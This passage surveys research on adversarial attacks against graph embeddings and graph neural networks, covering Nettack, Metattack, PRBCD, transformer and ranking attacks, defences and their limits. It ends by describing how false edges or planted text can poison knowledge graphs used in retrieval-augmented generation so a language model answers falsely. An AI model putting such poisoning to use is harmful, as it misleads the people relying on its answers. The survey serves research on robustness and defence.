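Some of the change in an embedding after an attack may come from randomness in the embedding method rather than from the edited edges. DeepWalk and node2vec sample random walks, initialize the vectors randomly and train them with stochastic gradient descent, so two runs on the same graph give different embeddings. Part of this difference is harmless, because rotating an embedding changes its coordinates but not the distances between nodes. Researchers therefore rotate one embedding to match the other as closely as possible before comparing them, a step called Procrustes alignment.

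*Spectral Dynamics of DeepWalk Embeddings for Dynamic Network Change-Point Detection* (2026) uses embeddings to find when the structure of a changing network shifted. Aligning the embeddings reduced the average error in locating the change from 2.44 to 1.12 time steps with DeepWalk, and from 19.56 to 5.20 with node2vec.

Embeddings from different runs still differ after alignment. Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, used each of five methods to embed each of five real graphs 30 times, changing only the random numbers. For node2vec and two similar methods, 20% to 80% of a node's nearest neighbours were the same in two runs, depending mainly on the graph. Under node2vec, nodes with a high PageRank were no more stable than other nodes, although random walks visit them more often.

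A node's nearest neighbours probably change between runs because of the same near-ties that make PageRank's order unstable. The angles between a node and its nearest neighbours hardly changed from run to run, but if many nodes are almost equally close, tiny changes in the angles are enough to replace most of the nearest ones. These near-ties would help an attacker who wants to change a list of similar nodes, but an experiment that only counts the changed neighbours would overstate the attack's effect, because it would include changes that would have happened anyway.

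Classification accuracy, by contrast, hardly varied between runs. The classifiers made about the same number of errors each time, but on different nodes. With AdaBoost, which combines many simple decision rules, fewer than 5% of nodes on most graphs received the same prediction in all 30 runs. Neural networks and random forests gave much more consistent predictions.

Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with more than 150,000 embeddings with 4 to 4,096 dimensions. Accuracy again varied little between runs. With node2vec, nearest neighbours and individual predictions generally became more stable as the number of dimensions increased. The most stable setting was not always the most accurate. *On the Surprising Behaviour of node2vec* (2022) also studies how settings affect stability.

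These studies make it very unlikely that random variation caused the 23% loss on PolBlogs. Random variation cannot explain the gap between 77.89% and 33.64% either, because the experiment also retrained the embeddings after random flips. Changes of 2% or 3% in the transfer tests are harder to judge, since the table gives no range over repeated runs. On Cora, the F1 score of a DeepWalk version that factorizes the matrix directly and samples no walks fell by 3.59% after 250 removals. This is close to the 3.97% for the usual version, so the randomness of the walks is not the main cause of the drop.

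Neither study of randomness edited any edges. To measure how an attack affects a single node or a list of neighbours, an experiment would have to compare the change after the attack with the change between two runs on the original graph, preferably over many runs.

Another limitation is that the graphs in the attack studies above are small, with 219 to 4,039 nodes. A budget of several percent usually means hundreds of edges. The experiments do not show whether the same percentage would do as much damage on a network with millions of nodes, or whether an attacker could make that many edits unnoticed.

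### Newer attacks and embedding drift

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 apply similar ideas to other models and kinds of edits. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) revisits poisoning attacks on link prediction, both targeted and general. In *IGA-LWP*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) attack models that predict the strength of a link, such as the number of messages between two people. Their attacker changes only the weights of existing links, using gradients from a graph neural network (GNN) to choose which ones. They report that the edits also work against DeepWalk and node2vec. They tested on four small networks, of 296 to 1,899 nodes.

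Other recent attacks try to change the embeddings without targeting a particular task. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) searches for the edge flips that cause the largest expected change in a GNN's embeddings. *PEANUT* (2026) has a similar aim but adds nodes. This approach suits an attacker who does not know how the embeddings will be used, but it does not show whether a large change in them makes any predictions worse.

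*Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measures both the change in the embeddings and the harm to predictions. In a signed graph, an edge can be positive, like a friendship, or negative, like a feud, so an attacker can also reverse an edge's sign. The paper analyses two simple embedding formulas. One adds up the features of a node's positive neighbours and subtracts those of its negative neighbours. This formula uses no random walks or training, so any change in its embeddings comes from the edits.

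If an edit changes the entry for nodes u and v in the adjacency matrix by δ, its own contribution to the expected squared change in the embeddings is

δ² × (average squared length of u's features + average squared length of v's features)

Adding or deleting an edge changes the entry by 1, while reversing a sign changes it by 2, from 1 to −1 or back. Because the formula squares this change, δ, reversing a sign contributes four times as much as adding or deleting an edge between the same two nodes.

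Edits that share a node can also strengthen or cancel each other. If a person gains one friend and loses another with identical features, that person's embedding stays the same. If the person instead gains two friends with those features, the embedding changes twice as much as it would with one, and the squared change is four times as large. The best set of edits therefore depends on the features as well as the edges, and choosing edits one by one without considering their interactions can waste part of the budget.

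Zhang and Zhang tested an attack based on this analysis on artificial graphs of 50 nodes and on two real signed networks, Highland Tribes and Bitcoin. The attack could change up to 5% of the edges. They measured embedding drift, the size of the change in the embeddings divided by their original size. They also trained a program to predict the signs of edges on the original graph and measured its AUC before and after the attack. AUC is the chance that the program scores a random positive edge above a random negative one. The table gives the results for the formula that adds and subtracts neighbours' features, with standard deviations for the loss of AUC.

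| Graph | Drift, random edits | Drift, attack | Loss of AUC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.195 | 0.357 | 0.032 ± 0.047 |
| Highland Tribes | 0.221 | 0.330 | 0.032 ± 0.068 |
| Bitcoin | 0.194 | 0.303 | 0.013 ± 0.007 |

The attack changed the embeddings by about a third of their size, clearly more than random edits did. Its effect on predictions was small, and on two of the three graphs the standard deviation of that effect was larger than its average. On Bitcoin, a simpler attack that made signs disagree with node features lowered AUC by 0.011, almost as much as the first attack did, but changed the embeddings only a third as much.

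The edits that Zhang and Zhang examined on an artificial graph may explain part of this difference. Many made relations within groups more positive and relations between groups more negative. Such edits move the embeddings a long way, but they also strengthen the pattern that helps a program predict which edges are positive.

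## Experiments on graph neural networks: lowering accuracy

Edits elsewhere in a graph can make a graph neural network (GNN) mislabel a node whose own edges and features are unchanged. According to Xu and colleagues, other nodes' influence on a prediction in a graph convolutional network (GCN) follows the probabilities of a random walk. An attacker who knows the graph can compute these probabilities without seeing the model.

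### Choosing nodes with a PageRank-like score

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used this connection to plan an attack that alters only a few ordinary accounts. Their attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its predictions, and cannot alter the nodes with the most edges, which represent celebrities. The attacker uses the graph's edges to choose a small number of other nodes, then adds the same vector to the features of each, leaving the edges unchanged.

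Let M be the transition matrix of a walker who may also stay put, so that a node with d neighbours sends the walker to each of them, or back to itself, with probability 1/(d + 1). The importance score of node i is

I_i = Σ_j (M^L)_ji

If one walker starts at every node, I_i is the expected number of walkers at node i after L steps. Ma and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a small change to node i's features raises the expected loss of an L-layer GCN in proportion to I_i. I_i resembles the term for walks of exactly L steps in the sum for PageRank.

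Two nodes of the same degree can have very different scores. With L = 1, a node with ten neighbours that have no other edges scores 5.1. If each neighbour has 100 edges instead, the score is 0.19, because the node is then one of 101 entries in each neighbour's average.

In tests, the score was good at raising the loss but poor at causing errors. As the attacker made the feature changes stronger, the loss kept rising almost in proportion, while accuracy soon stopped falling. Once the network mislabels a node, pushing that node further adds to the loss but causes no new error. High-scoring nodes may also influence the same neighbours, which wastes part of the budget. Ma and colleagues therefore corrected the score for overlapping influence:

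1. For every node j, list the 30 nodes where an L-step walk from j is most likely to end.
2. Pick the permitted node that appears on the largest number of lists.
3. Discard those lists, and rule out the chosen node's direct neighbours as later picks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

The table shows percent accuracy on the Cora citation graph after changes to 1% of the nodes. The attacker could not choose from the roughly 10% of nodes with the most edges. JK-Net is a GNN that combines the outputs of all its layers.

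| Nodes chosen by | GCN, 2 layers | JK-Net, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Random choice | 81.3 | 68.8 |
| Degree | 78.2 | 60.7 |
| PageRank | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| Importance score | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| Corrected score | 78.5 | 52.7 |

On the deeper network, choosing nodes by the uncorrected score or by PageRank lowered accuracy less than choosing them at random. The correction made a large difference there but hardly any on the two-layer GCN, where choosing by degree worked just as well. A node in a seven-layer network can influence others up to seven edges away, which probably explains why the same budget lowered accuracy so much more there.

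Ma and colleagues did use some information from the network they were attacking. They chose which features to change using its gradients, averaged over all nodes, as a stand-in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) called the experiments the paper's main weakness and doubted that a real attacker could change 1% of the nodes.

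A follow-up by Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, dealt with the gradients by taking them from 20 separately trained GCNs. It also gave the correction a firmer basis. Under the same kind of assumptions, the network mislabels node j once the chosen set S has enough influence on it:

Σ_{i∈S} (M^L)_ji > θ_j

The threshold θ_j is high if the network was confident about node j, and low if the feature change pushes strongly against j's true class. The attacker does not know the thresholds, and finding the best set would be NP-hard even if they did. But if the thresholds are random and uniformly distributed, the attacker only needs to maximize Σ_j min(Σ_{i∈S} (M^L)_ji, a), where the cap a keeps any influence on a node beyond a from counting. Picking nodes one at a time is then guaranteed to reach a fixed share of the best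 possible value.

On Cora, this lowered the accuracy of a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 87.7% to 55.9%. The earlier corrected score lowered it almost as far, to 57.5%, and random choice lowered it to 71.5%. The test shows that the attack works without any access to the model. *GAIM* (2024) objects that attacks of this type choose the nodes and the feature changes in separate steps, which can miss the best combination.

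### Nettack: one target at a time

Most research on lowering accuracy changes edges. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced in 2018, tries to change the label of a single target node. It uses a surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the step that sets negative values to zero. The two layers' weight matrices then merge into one matrix W, and the network's scores for all nodes and classes are

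Â²XW

where X holds the node features and Â is the adjacency matrix after adding self-loops and scaling by degree. Nettack trains W once on the original graph and then keeps it fixed, which avoids the nested optimization of poisoning. For a target v with original label c₀, it looks for edits that maximize

max_{c≠c₀} [Â²XW]_vc − [Â²XW]_vc₀

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed, measured in log-probabilities. The program scores every permitted edit, makes the best one and repeats until it has used the budget. Only the target's row of Â² affects the score, and a formula updates each entry in that row in constant time.

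Suppose a simplified network computes the target's margin as the average of contributions from the target and its neighbours. The target and its three neighbours each contribute 1, and every new neighbour from another class contributes −1. The first new link lowers the margin from 1 to 0.6, and the second to 0.33. The fifth lowers it to −0.11, and the network mislabels the target. In general, a new neighbour that contributes x to an average of m terms with mean μ changes the average by (x − μ)/(m + 1). Each link therefore does less harm than the one before, and well-connected targets are harder to attack. If the target had 30 neighbours instead of three, the attacker would need 32 new links.

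Nettack tests whether the degree distribution stays similar, and it adds a new word to a paper's features only if that word occurs often enough elsewhere with words the paper already contains. Jin and colleagues note that influencer attacks, which don't change the target's own edges, did less damage than direct attacks with the same budget. This fits the random-walk picture, in which influence spreads out as it travels.

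### Metattack: lowering accuracy everywhere

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, aimed at a model's overall accuracy instead. Their attack, known as Metattack, takes the training process into account when it chooses each edge:

1. Train a surrogate GCN on the current graph for 100 steps, keeping track of how every step depends on the edges.
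2. Compute how a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix would alter the loss after training.
3. Make the single edge flip with the largest estimated effect, within limits similar to Nettack's.
4. Start again from new random weights, until the budget runs out.

The attacker knows only the labels in the training set, 10% of the total. In the strongest version, a model first predicts the other labels, and the attacker then tries to raise the loss on those predicted labels.

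The table gives the percentage of nodes that each model mislabelled when the number of edits was 5% of the number of edges. DICE, the label-based method that Mara and colleagues also tested, had access to all the true labels.

| Graph | GCN, no attack | GCN, DICE | GCN, Metattack | DeepWalk, no attack | DeepWalk, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 28.1 |
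| Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 34.8 | 34.6 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 5.3 | 59.0 |

Metattack lowered accuracy far more than DICE, although DICE uses more information. On Citeseer, the poisoned GCN was less accurate than a simple classifier that ignores the graph. The same edits had no effect on DeepWalk on Citeseer, but on PolBlogs, which has two classes, they made DeepWalk less accurate than guessing.

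Zügner and Günnemann also changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML and found that the edits lowered accuracy mainly by corrupting the weights learned in training. Weights trained on the original graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only about 50%, even on the original graph. An operator who trained on a copy of the graph from before the edits would avoid most of the loss, though an attacker who expected this would choose different edits.

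About 80% of Metattack's edits on Cora-ML added edges, and 71% added edges between nodes of different classes. The added edges otherwise looked ordinary. Their endpoints had degrees similar to those of other nodes and had been only slightly farther apart than average. Joining different classes cannot fully explain the damage to accuracy, because DICE also does this and has much less effect.

The results were weaker when the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes. With 10% of the edges changed, the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 21.2%, but on Citeseer it rose only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

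### Newer ways to search for harmful edges

Both attacks need a lot of computation on large graphs because they consider so many pairs of nodes. *GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) uses small recurring subgraphs to narrow the search. There are 30 connected patterns of two to five nodes, with 73 distinct positions in them. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each position and keeps only the nodes whose two highest counts are for the end of a five-node path and the tip of the long arm of a five-node fork. It then uses Nettack's surrogate model to choose which of these candidates to connect to the target or disconnect from it.

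The idea came from the nodes that earlier attacks chose. On Cora, 24% of nodes belong to this group, but an attack called SGAttack chose them for 51% of its first edits. But on Citeseer, another attack, FGA, chose them for 20% of its first edits, about their share of all nodes.

Alom and colleagues compared the attacks on five graphs. The table shows the average share of targets that the models mislabelled, in percent.

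| Attack | 1 edge | 3 edges | 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 28 | 38 |
| Nettack | 43 | 56 | 61 |
| SGAttack | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| PRBCD | 43 | 59 | 67 |
| GOttack | 44 | 61 | 68 |

GOttack's lead is small, and SGAttack did better with a single edge. GOttack has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 55% as long as the fastest competitor. Alom and colleagues attribute its success to distance, arguing that the nodes it chooses lie at the edge of the graph and so tend to have different labels from the target. Their theorem on this point is unconvincing, because a node in the middle of a long chain is also the end of some five-node path. The experiments support the choice of nodes more strongly than they support the explanation.

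PRBCD, the strongest of the older attacks at five edges, can handle much larger graphs. It gives every possible flip a probability, adjusts the probabilities with gradients, and keeps their sum within the budget. It then draws sets of flips from these probabilities and uses the most damaging set. OGB-Arxiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, has more than 14 billion pairs of nodes, so PRBCD works on a random block of pairs at a time.

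*Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) used PRBCD on this graph to test a defence that edits the graph again before making predictions. With a budget of 20% of the edges, the attack made linked papers less similar in labels and features. The defence removed 77% of the attacker's edges but also 30% of the existing ones. If most of the attacker's edits were additions, more than half of the edges the defence deleted were genuine.

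Following gradients can also lead an attacker to a poor choice of edits, because gradients treat edges as if they could partly exist. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a collection of possible edits and repeatedly varies and recombines the most damaging ones. It needs only the model's outputs. On average, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack, so experiments that relied on gradients had underestimated how vulnerable the models were.

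### Graph transformers and random-walk encodings

A graph transformer lets each node use information from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Most such models learn about the edges from positional encodings, extra numbers that describe each node's position in the graph. GRIT, for example, uses the probabilities that a random walk from node i is at node j after 0, 1, 2 and more steps. Adding or removing a single edge can change these probabilities for many pairs of nodes.

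*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) designed gradient attacks for GRIT and four other models. GRIT was the only one of the five that needed no special treatment, because it uses exact random-walk probabilities, which change smoothly with the weight of an edge, unlike DeepWalk's sampled walks. For encodings based on shortest paths, Foth and colleagues had to construct a smooth substitute that agrees with the real model on ordinary graphs.

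Other transformers use eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix computed from its edges and degrees. A spectral attack estimates how edge flips would change these eigenvectors, much as Bojchevski and Günnemann did for DeepWalk. If an edit changes the Laplacian by δL, the eigenvector u_i changes by approximately

Σ_{j≠i} (u_jᵀ δL u_i)/(λ_i − λ_j) · u_j

where λ_i is the eigenvalue of u_i. The change is large when two eigenvalues are close together, the same weakness that makes HITS unstable. Unfortunately for the attacker, the estimate is also least reliable then. Against SAN, a transformer with spectral encodings, edits chosen this way did less damage on one dataset than edits designed for an ordinary GCN. *PEANUT*, which uses eigenvectors to decide how to connect new nodes, also reduced accuracy when models predicted a number for a whole graph.

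The most realistic test by Foth and colleagues was on fake news detection. Each graph represents a news article and the users who retweeted it, and the model predicts whether the article is fake. The attacker adds retweets by users from other graphs in the dataset. Changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy. The graphs in the two datasets have 58 and 131 nodes on average, so 2% of the edges is roughly one to three retweets. However, the attacker knew the model fully, and the tests covered only 50 graphs from each dataset.

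Transformers were only sometimes more fragile than older GNNs. The GCN withstood the fake-news attacks better than some of the transformers, but SAN, also a transformer, was surprisingly robust. On artificial graphs with six groups of nodes, all the transformers did better than the older models at small attack budgets.

### Defences and the attacks designed for them

Many of the edges that attackers add join dissimilar nodes, so one defence, GCN-Jaccard, deletes edges between nodes with few features in common. An attacker who knows this rule can avoid it by adding edges only between nodes that share enough features. Attacks that take the defence into account are called adaptive.

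Researchers tested most early defences only against existing attacks such as Nettack and Metattack. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues designed adaptive attacks for popular defences and found that most were little or no more robust than an ordinary GNN. Foth and colleagues cite this work as their reason for designing a separate attack for each transformer.

A defence that stops only standard attacks may still be useful if few real attackers know which defence they face, but this protection could disappear as soon as an attacker learns how the defence works. Ngo and colleagues point out that defenders generally have no prior knowledge of the attack.

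A stronger defense is adversarial training, in which an attack searches for edits that raise the model's loss and training adjusts the weights to lower it again. Foth and colleagues trained Graphormer, which had been one of the least robust transformers, against their own adaptive attacks. It then withstood the fake-news attacks much better than a GCN given the same kind of training, which had gained little. They suggest that a transformer can learn to give less attention to suspicious nodes, whereas the graph's edges largely fix the weights in a GCN's averages. Searching for edits at every step makes adversarial training slow, so *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains a second network to generate them.

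Adversarial training also helped a program that detects intrusions in computer networks. In *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026), nodes are computers and edges are connections between them. In the attack, compromised computers opened as many as 20 extra connections to random others. For a botnet called Menti, the average detection rate under one form of this attack was 0.027 for the original model and 0.926 after adversarial training. The training used a milder version of the test attack, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle other kinds of attack.

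Even an adaptive test shows only that one particular search failed, and a better search may succeed. *EvA*, for example, found much more damaging edits than earlier searches had. Ruling out every attack within a budget requires a certificate.

### When an edit changes the right answer

An attack exposes a model's weakness only if the original label is still correct after the edit. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) gives an example in which adding or deleting one edge in a molecule's graph changed a model's prediction. The edited graphs did not represent valid molecules, so the correct prediction is unclear. Foth and colleagues left molecules out of their tests because they saw little practical relevance in attacking molecular graphs.

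In other cases the label stays the same, but the evidence for it disappears. Suppose people in two groups of equal size are friends with 10% of their own group and 1% of the other. A member of group A has two friends, both in A, and an attacker adds three friends from B. Judging by the friendships alone, the person is now 11 times as likely to belong to B as to A. Even the best possible classifier would answer B, so the error comes from the falsified data rather than from a fragile model.

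This happened in the experiment with six groups, where the model must assign every node to its group but is given the label of only one node per group. Most of the attack's edits involved these labelled nodes, and even random edits lowered accuracy considerably. When Foth and colleagues prohibited changes to the labelled nodes' edges, the attack became much weaker. On a dataset of Reddit discussions without node features, accuracy fell almost to zero when the attacker could change up to 80% of the edges. After so many changes, little remains of the original discussion, and the original label may no longer be right.

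Limiting how noticeable an attack can be does not solve this problem. Nettack's test compares the degrees of all nodes in the graph, so an edit that replaces most of one target's neighbours can pass.

The fake-news experiment largely avoids the objection. Whether an article is true does not depend on who retweets it, and the attacker could not change the article or the original retweets. The model still had all the original evidence, but a few added retweets were enough to make it misclassify the article.

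## Experiments on retrieval: pushing a node down the ranking

Many programs use graph neural networks (GNNs) to rank nodes rather than label them. For example, a search for papers on a subject lists them by how similar their representations are to the query, with the closest match first. An attacker who wants a paper to go unread only has to move it down this list, even if its predicted topic stays correct.

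Let s(q, v) be the similarity between a query q and a node v. The position of a target node t in the list is

r(t) = 1 + (number of nodes v with s(q, v) > s(q, t))

Let m(t) be the target's classification margin, and let primes mark values after the attack. With the same budget of edge flips, the two aims are

ranking: make r′(t) − r(t) as large as possible

accuracy: make m′(t) < 0

If an edit lowers a paper's similarity to a query from 0.82 to 0.80, and forty other papers have similarities between these values, the paper drops forty places, perhaps from 5th to 45th, where few people would look. The same edit might lower its classification margin only from 0.90 to 0.88, which would leave its predicted topic unchanged. Conversely, if no other paper had a similarity between 0.60 and 0.82, a fall from 0.82 to 0.61 would not change the paper's rank, but so large a change in its representation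 might well make its predicted topic wrong.

A ranking attack lowers the target by one place for each rival that overtakes it, so there is no single threshold for success. How far the target falls depends on how many rivals have scores close to its own. The target can fall this way even under a rank-stable algorithm.

### Learning which edges to delete

Hosseini, Hamidi Rad and colleagues, in *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation*, consider an attacker who can delete up to five of the target's own edges. The attacker does not know the model's weights, but can measure the target's utility, which is its average similarity to the queries that concern it. The attack has four steps:

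1. Measure the target's utility on the full graph, then again with each of its edges deleted in turn. The drop in utility is that edge's label, or zero if the utility rises.
2. Sample several neighbourhoods of the target. Each contains the target, its direct neighbours and a random selection of nodes farther away, up to a size limit.
3. Describe each of the target's edges by its surroundings in each sampled neighbourhood, and train a scorer to predict the edge's label from this description.
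4. Average the scorer's predictions for each edge over the neighbourhoods, and delete the edges with the highest averages.

Hosseini and colleagues sample neighbourhoods because a search program may use only part of the graph around a node, and that part can vary.

The attack needs no gradients, but it needs a lot of access because the attacker has to try every deletion and observe the result. After doing this for a target, the attacker could delete the edges whose individual removal caused the largest drops. Hosseini and colleagues did not include this rule in their comparison, so their results do not show how much the sampling and the scorer contribute.

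The experiments tested the attack on two citation graphs, PubMed (19,717 papers) and CoraFull (19,793 papers), and on a product graph, Amazon-Photo (7,650 products). The retrieval models were GCA and EPAGCL, two GNNs that learn without labels by comparing altered copies of the graph. In the table, the degree rule deletes the target's edges to its lowest-degree neighbours, and the PageRank rule deletes its edges to the neighbours with the highest Personalized PageRank. The numbers are the average drop in rank after five deletions, and a negative number means the targets rose.

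| Method | PubMed, GCA | PubMed, EPAGCL | Amazon, GCA | Amazon, EPAGCL | CoraFull, GCA | CoraFull, EPAGCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | 81.1 | 76.8 | 12.8 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 17.0 |
| Degree rule | 25.0 | 27.6 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| PageRank rule | 18.3 | 21.1 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| Random | −14.4 | 13.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| VIKING | −13.0 | 15.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
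| Nettack | −30.1 | 14.1 | −0.5 | 2.9 | 18.0 | 2.6 |

The new attack pushed targets furthest down the ranking in all six settings. The degree rule, which requires no trial deletions, came second in five of them and pushed targets down 31% to 64% as far as the new attack did. NAG-R, another black-box attack, lowered targets by 23 places on PubMed with GCA but did not finish within four days on CoraFull.

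A fall of 81 places is only 0.4% of the PubMed list. It would matter a great deal for a paper ranked 1st but hardly at all for one ranked 9,000th. Hosseini and colleagues do not report the targets' original ranks.

Five deletions can also be a large edit. The edge counts for these graphs probably include each edge twice, once in each direction. If so, the average PubMed paper has 4.5 edges, the average CoraFull paper 6.4 and the average Amazon product 31. Five deletions would then disconnect an average PubMed paper from the graph. When a target has five edges or fewer, every method that uses all its deletions on those edges removes all of them and gets the same result. Since the methods' results differ so much on PubMed, either most targets had more edges than average or the methods were not all limited to the same edges.

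Hosseini and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the deletions in a larger budget act synergistically. On PubMed with GCA, the first deletion lowered targets by 38 places on average, while the fifth added fewer than 4. One would expect this pattern if each deletion had a separate effect and the program made the most harmful ones first. The method cannot look for synergistic combinations anyway, because it adds up predictions for single edges.

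It is also unclear whether the models were retrained after each attack. If they were, some of the changes in ranking could come from randomness in training, as can happen with random-walk embeddings.

### Why Nettack sometimes raised its targets

On PubMed with GCA, Nettack's edits raised targets by 30 places on average. Random deletions raised them by 14, and deleting the edges that a link-prediction model scored as least likely raised them by 40. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some edges add noise, so removing them improves the target's representation, and that this is more likely in sparse graphs. The graph alone cannot explain the rise, though, because random deletions on PubMed lowered targets by 14 places when the model was EPAGCL.

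Nettack did much better on CoraFull with GCA, where it came second at every budget. It lowered targets by 3.7 places with one deletion and 18.0 with five, while the degree rule lowered them by 2.8 and 13.2.

The test disadvantages Nettack in two ways. Nettack is designed to change a node's label, so it picks edits that lower the classification margin, regardless of their effect on the target's similarity to a query. It can also normally add edges and change features, whereas the task here is to delete edges. Hosseini and colleagues state that all methods had the same budget and evaluation protocol, which suggests that Nettack could only delete edges.

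Allowing only deletions can leave Nettack without any useful edit. In the previous section's example of a target with three neighbours, deleting neighbours leaves the margin at 1, so only additions can change the label. The comparison therefore shows that a tool for changing labels does not reliably lower ranks when limited to deletions. It leaves open how well Nettack's search would work if it could add edges and were designed to lower the target's similarity to a query.

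The result is also not the victory over attackers with more access that Hosseini and colleagues claim. Nettack trains its own surrogate, and VIKING chooses flips from the node labels. Their paper instead says that Nettack has access to the model's internal parameters and that VIKING needs the model's gradients.

### Can degree or PageRank predict the fall?

A companion study, *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, trains its scorer on changes in rank instead of similarity. The scorer takes as input the representations of the two nodes that an edge joins, and optionally their degrees. The tests used a graph convolutional network (GCN) and GraphSAGE, both GNNs trained without labels. The table gives the percentage of targets that each method demoted.

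| Method | GCN, Cora | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PubMed | GraphSAGE, Cora | GraphSAGE, CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 60 | 81 | 79 | 53 | 85 | 81 |
| Degree rule | 38 | 61 | 67 | 36 | 57 | 70 |
| PageRank rule | 38 | 58 | 71 | 36 | 52 | 73 |
| VIKING | 29 | 47 | 61 | 29 | 43 | 65 |

A drop of one place seems to count as a success here, so these rates give little information about how far targets fell. On Cora, the best method still failed to lower 40% to 47% of targets.

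The simple rules worked better on larger graphs. The study attributes this to larger graphs being denser, but the rules succeeded more often on CiteSeer than on Cora, even though CiteSeer has fewer edges per node. A more likely explanation is that a larger graph has more nodes with nearly the same similarity as the target, so a small change is more likely to lower the target's rank.

The study also claims to prove that no rule based on degree or PageRank can predict how far a target will fall. The argument uses a GNN with k layers, simplified in the same way as Nettack's surrogate. Deleting the edge between nodes i and j then changes the target's representation z_t by approximately

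Δz_t ≈ −Σ [(A^(l−1))_ti z_j^(k−l) + (A^(l−1))_tj z_i^(k−l)], for l = 1, …, k

Here (A^(l−1))_ti counts the walks of l − 1 steps from the target to i, and z_j^(k−l) is the representation of j after k − l layers. The effect therefore depends on walks of several steps. According to the proof, degree and PageRank describe only a node's direct connections, so neither can predict the effect.

This is true of degree but not of PageRank, which adds up walks of every length. The theorem covers only the degrees of the two nodes, and even for degree the proof is incomplete, because a simple quantity can sometimes track a complicated one.

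A small example proves the claim for both degree and PageRank. Suppose a network represents each paper by adding its word counts to those of its neighbours. A target paper contains the query word and one other word, once each. It has two neighbours, a and b, which have no other edges. Paper a contains only the query word, and paper b only the other word. The target's cosine similarity to the query is 0.71. Deleting the edge to a lowers it to 0.45, while deleting the edge to b raises it to 0.89.

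The two neighbours have the same position in the graph, so any score computed from the edges alone, such as degree, PageRank or Personalized PageRank, is the same for both. Yet one deletion harms the target and the other helps it, so an attacker has to know something about the features or the model's output to choose correctly.

However, this rules out only a perfect rule. The degree and PageRank rules lowered targets much further than random deletions in all six of Hosseini and colleagues' settings, so both help identify which edges matter. If the program ranks nodes by PageRank itself, features don't affect the ranking, and the exact formula for one page's edits predicts every new score.

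Hosseini and colleagues' manuscript is marked "Submitted to WWW 2026", the ACM Web Conference. The laboratory of Morteza Zihayat, one of the coauthors, lists *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation* in that conference's proceedings, but without page numbers. The listing mentions countermeasures that are not in the manuscript, so the final version may differ. The companion study is an anonymous manuscript with no journal or conference named.

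### Knowledge graphs that supply language models

Rankings also determine what some language models read before they answer a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up passages related to the question and gives them to the model. Some versions first turn the documents into a knowledge graph, whose nodes are entities such as people or drugs and whose edges are relations, stored as triples such as (aspirin, treats, headache).

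HippoRAG 2 uses Personalized PageRank for this search. As *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) explains, the graph contains both entities and passages. Edges connect entities that occur in the same triple, phrases with similar meanings, and each passage with the entities it mentions. The walker restarts at nodes related to the question, so passages close to those nodes get high scores.

In an invented example, a question's only entity links to three relevant passages, and none of these nodes has other edges. If every restart returns the walker to the entity and ε = 0.15, each passage scores 0.153. An attacker then adds false edges from the entity to two irrelevant passages that have no other edges. All five passages now score 0.092, so a program that passes on only three may include both irrelevant ones.

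Accidental damage is easier to withstand. *A2RAG* (2026) tested a system that runs Personalized PageRank on a graph to locate passages in the original text. After random deletions of nodes and their edges, the system found more of the relevant evidence than systems that used only the graph or only the text. A random walk can reach a passage by many routes, and random deletions are unlikely to cut all of them. The deletions also left the original text intact.

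The location of the damage also matters. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) added false triples or removed true ones within two steps of the entities in a question. As the share of altered triples rose from 10% to 50%, several existing systems got worse, because false triples led the search away from the right evidence and missing ones broke the path to it. The performance of a system designed to cope with such errors hardly changed. These edits were not optimized to cause harm, but an attacker who can guess the question could target the same area.

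### Poisoning the text behind the graph

Earlier attacks on knowledge graphs mostly inserted triples to disrupt the prediction of missing links, according to *RAG Safety* (2025). An attacker who targets a language model usually wants it to give a false answer, and may change the ranking of passages to get one. An outsider can try this by publishing text that the system will later collect and convert into triples.

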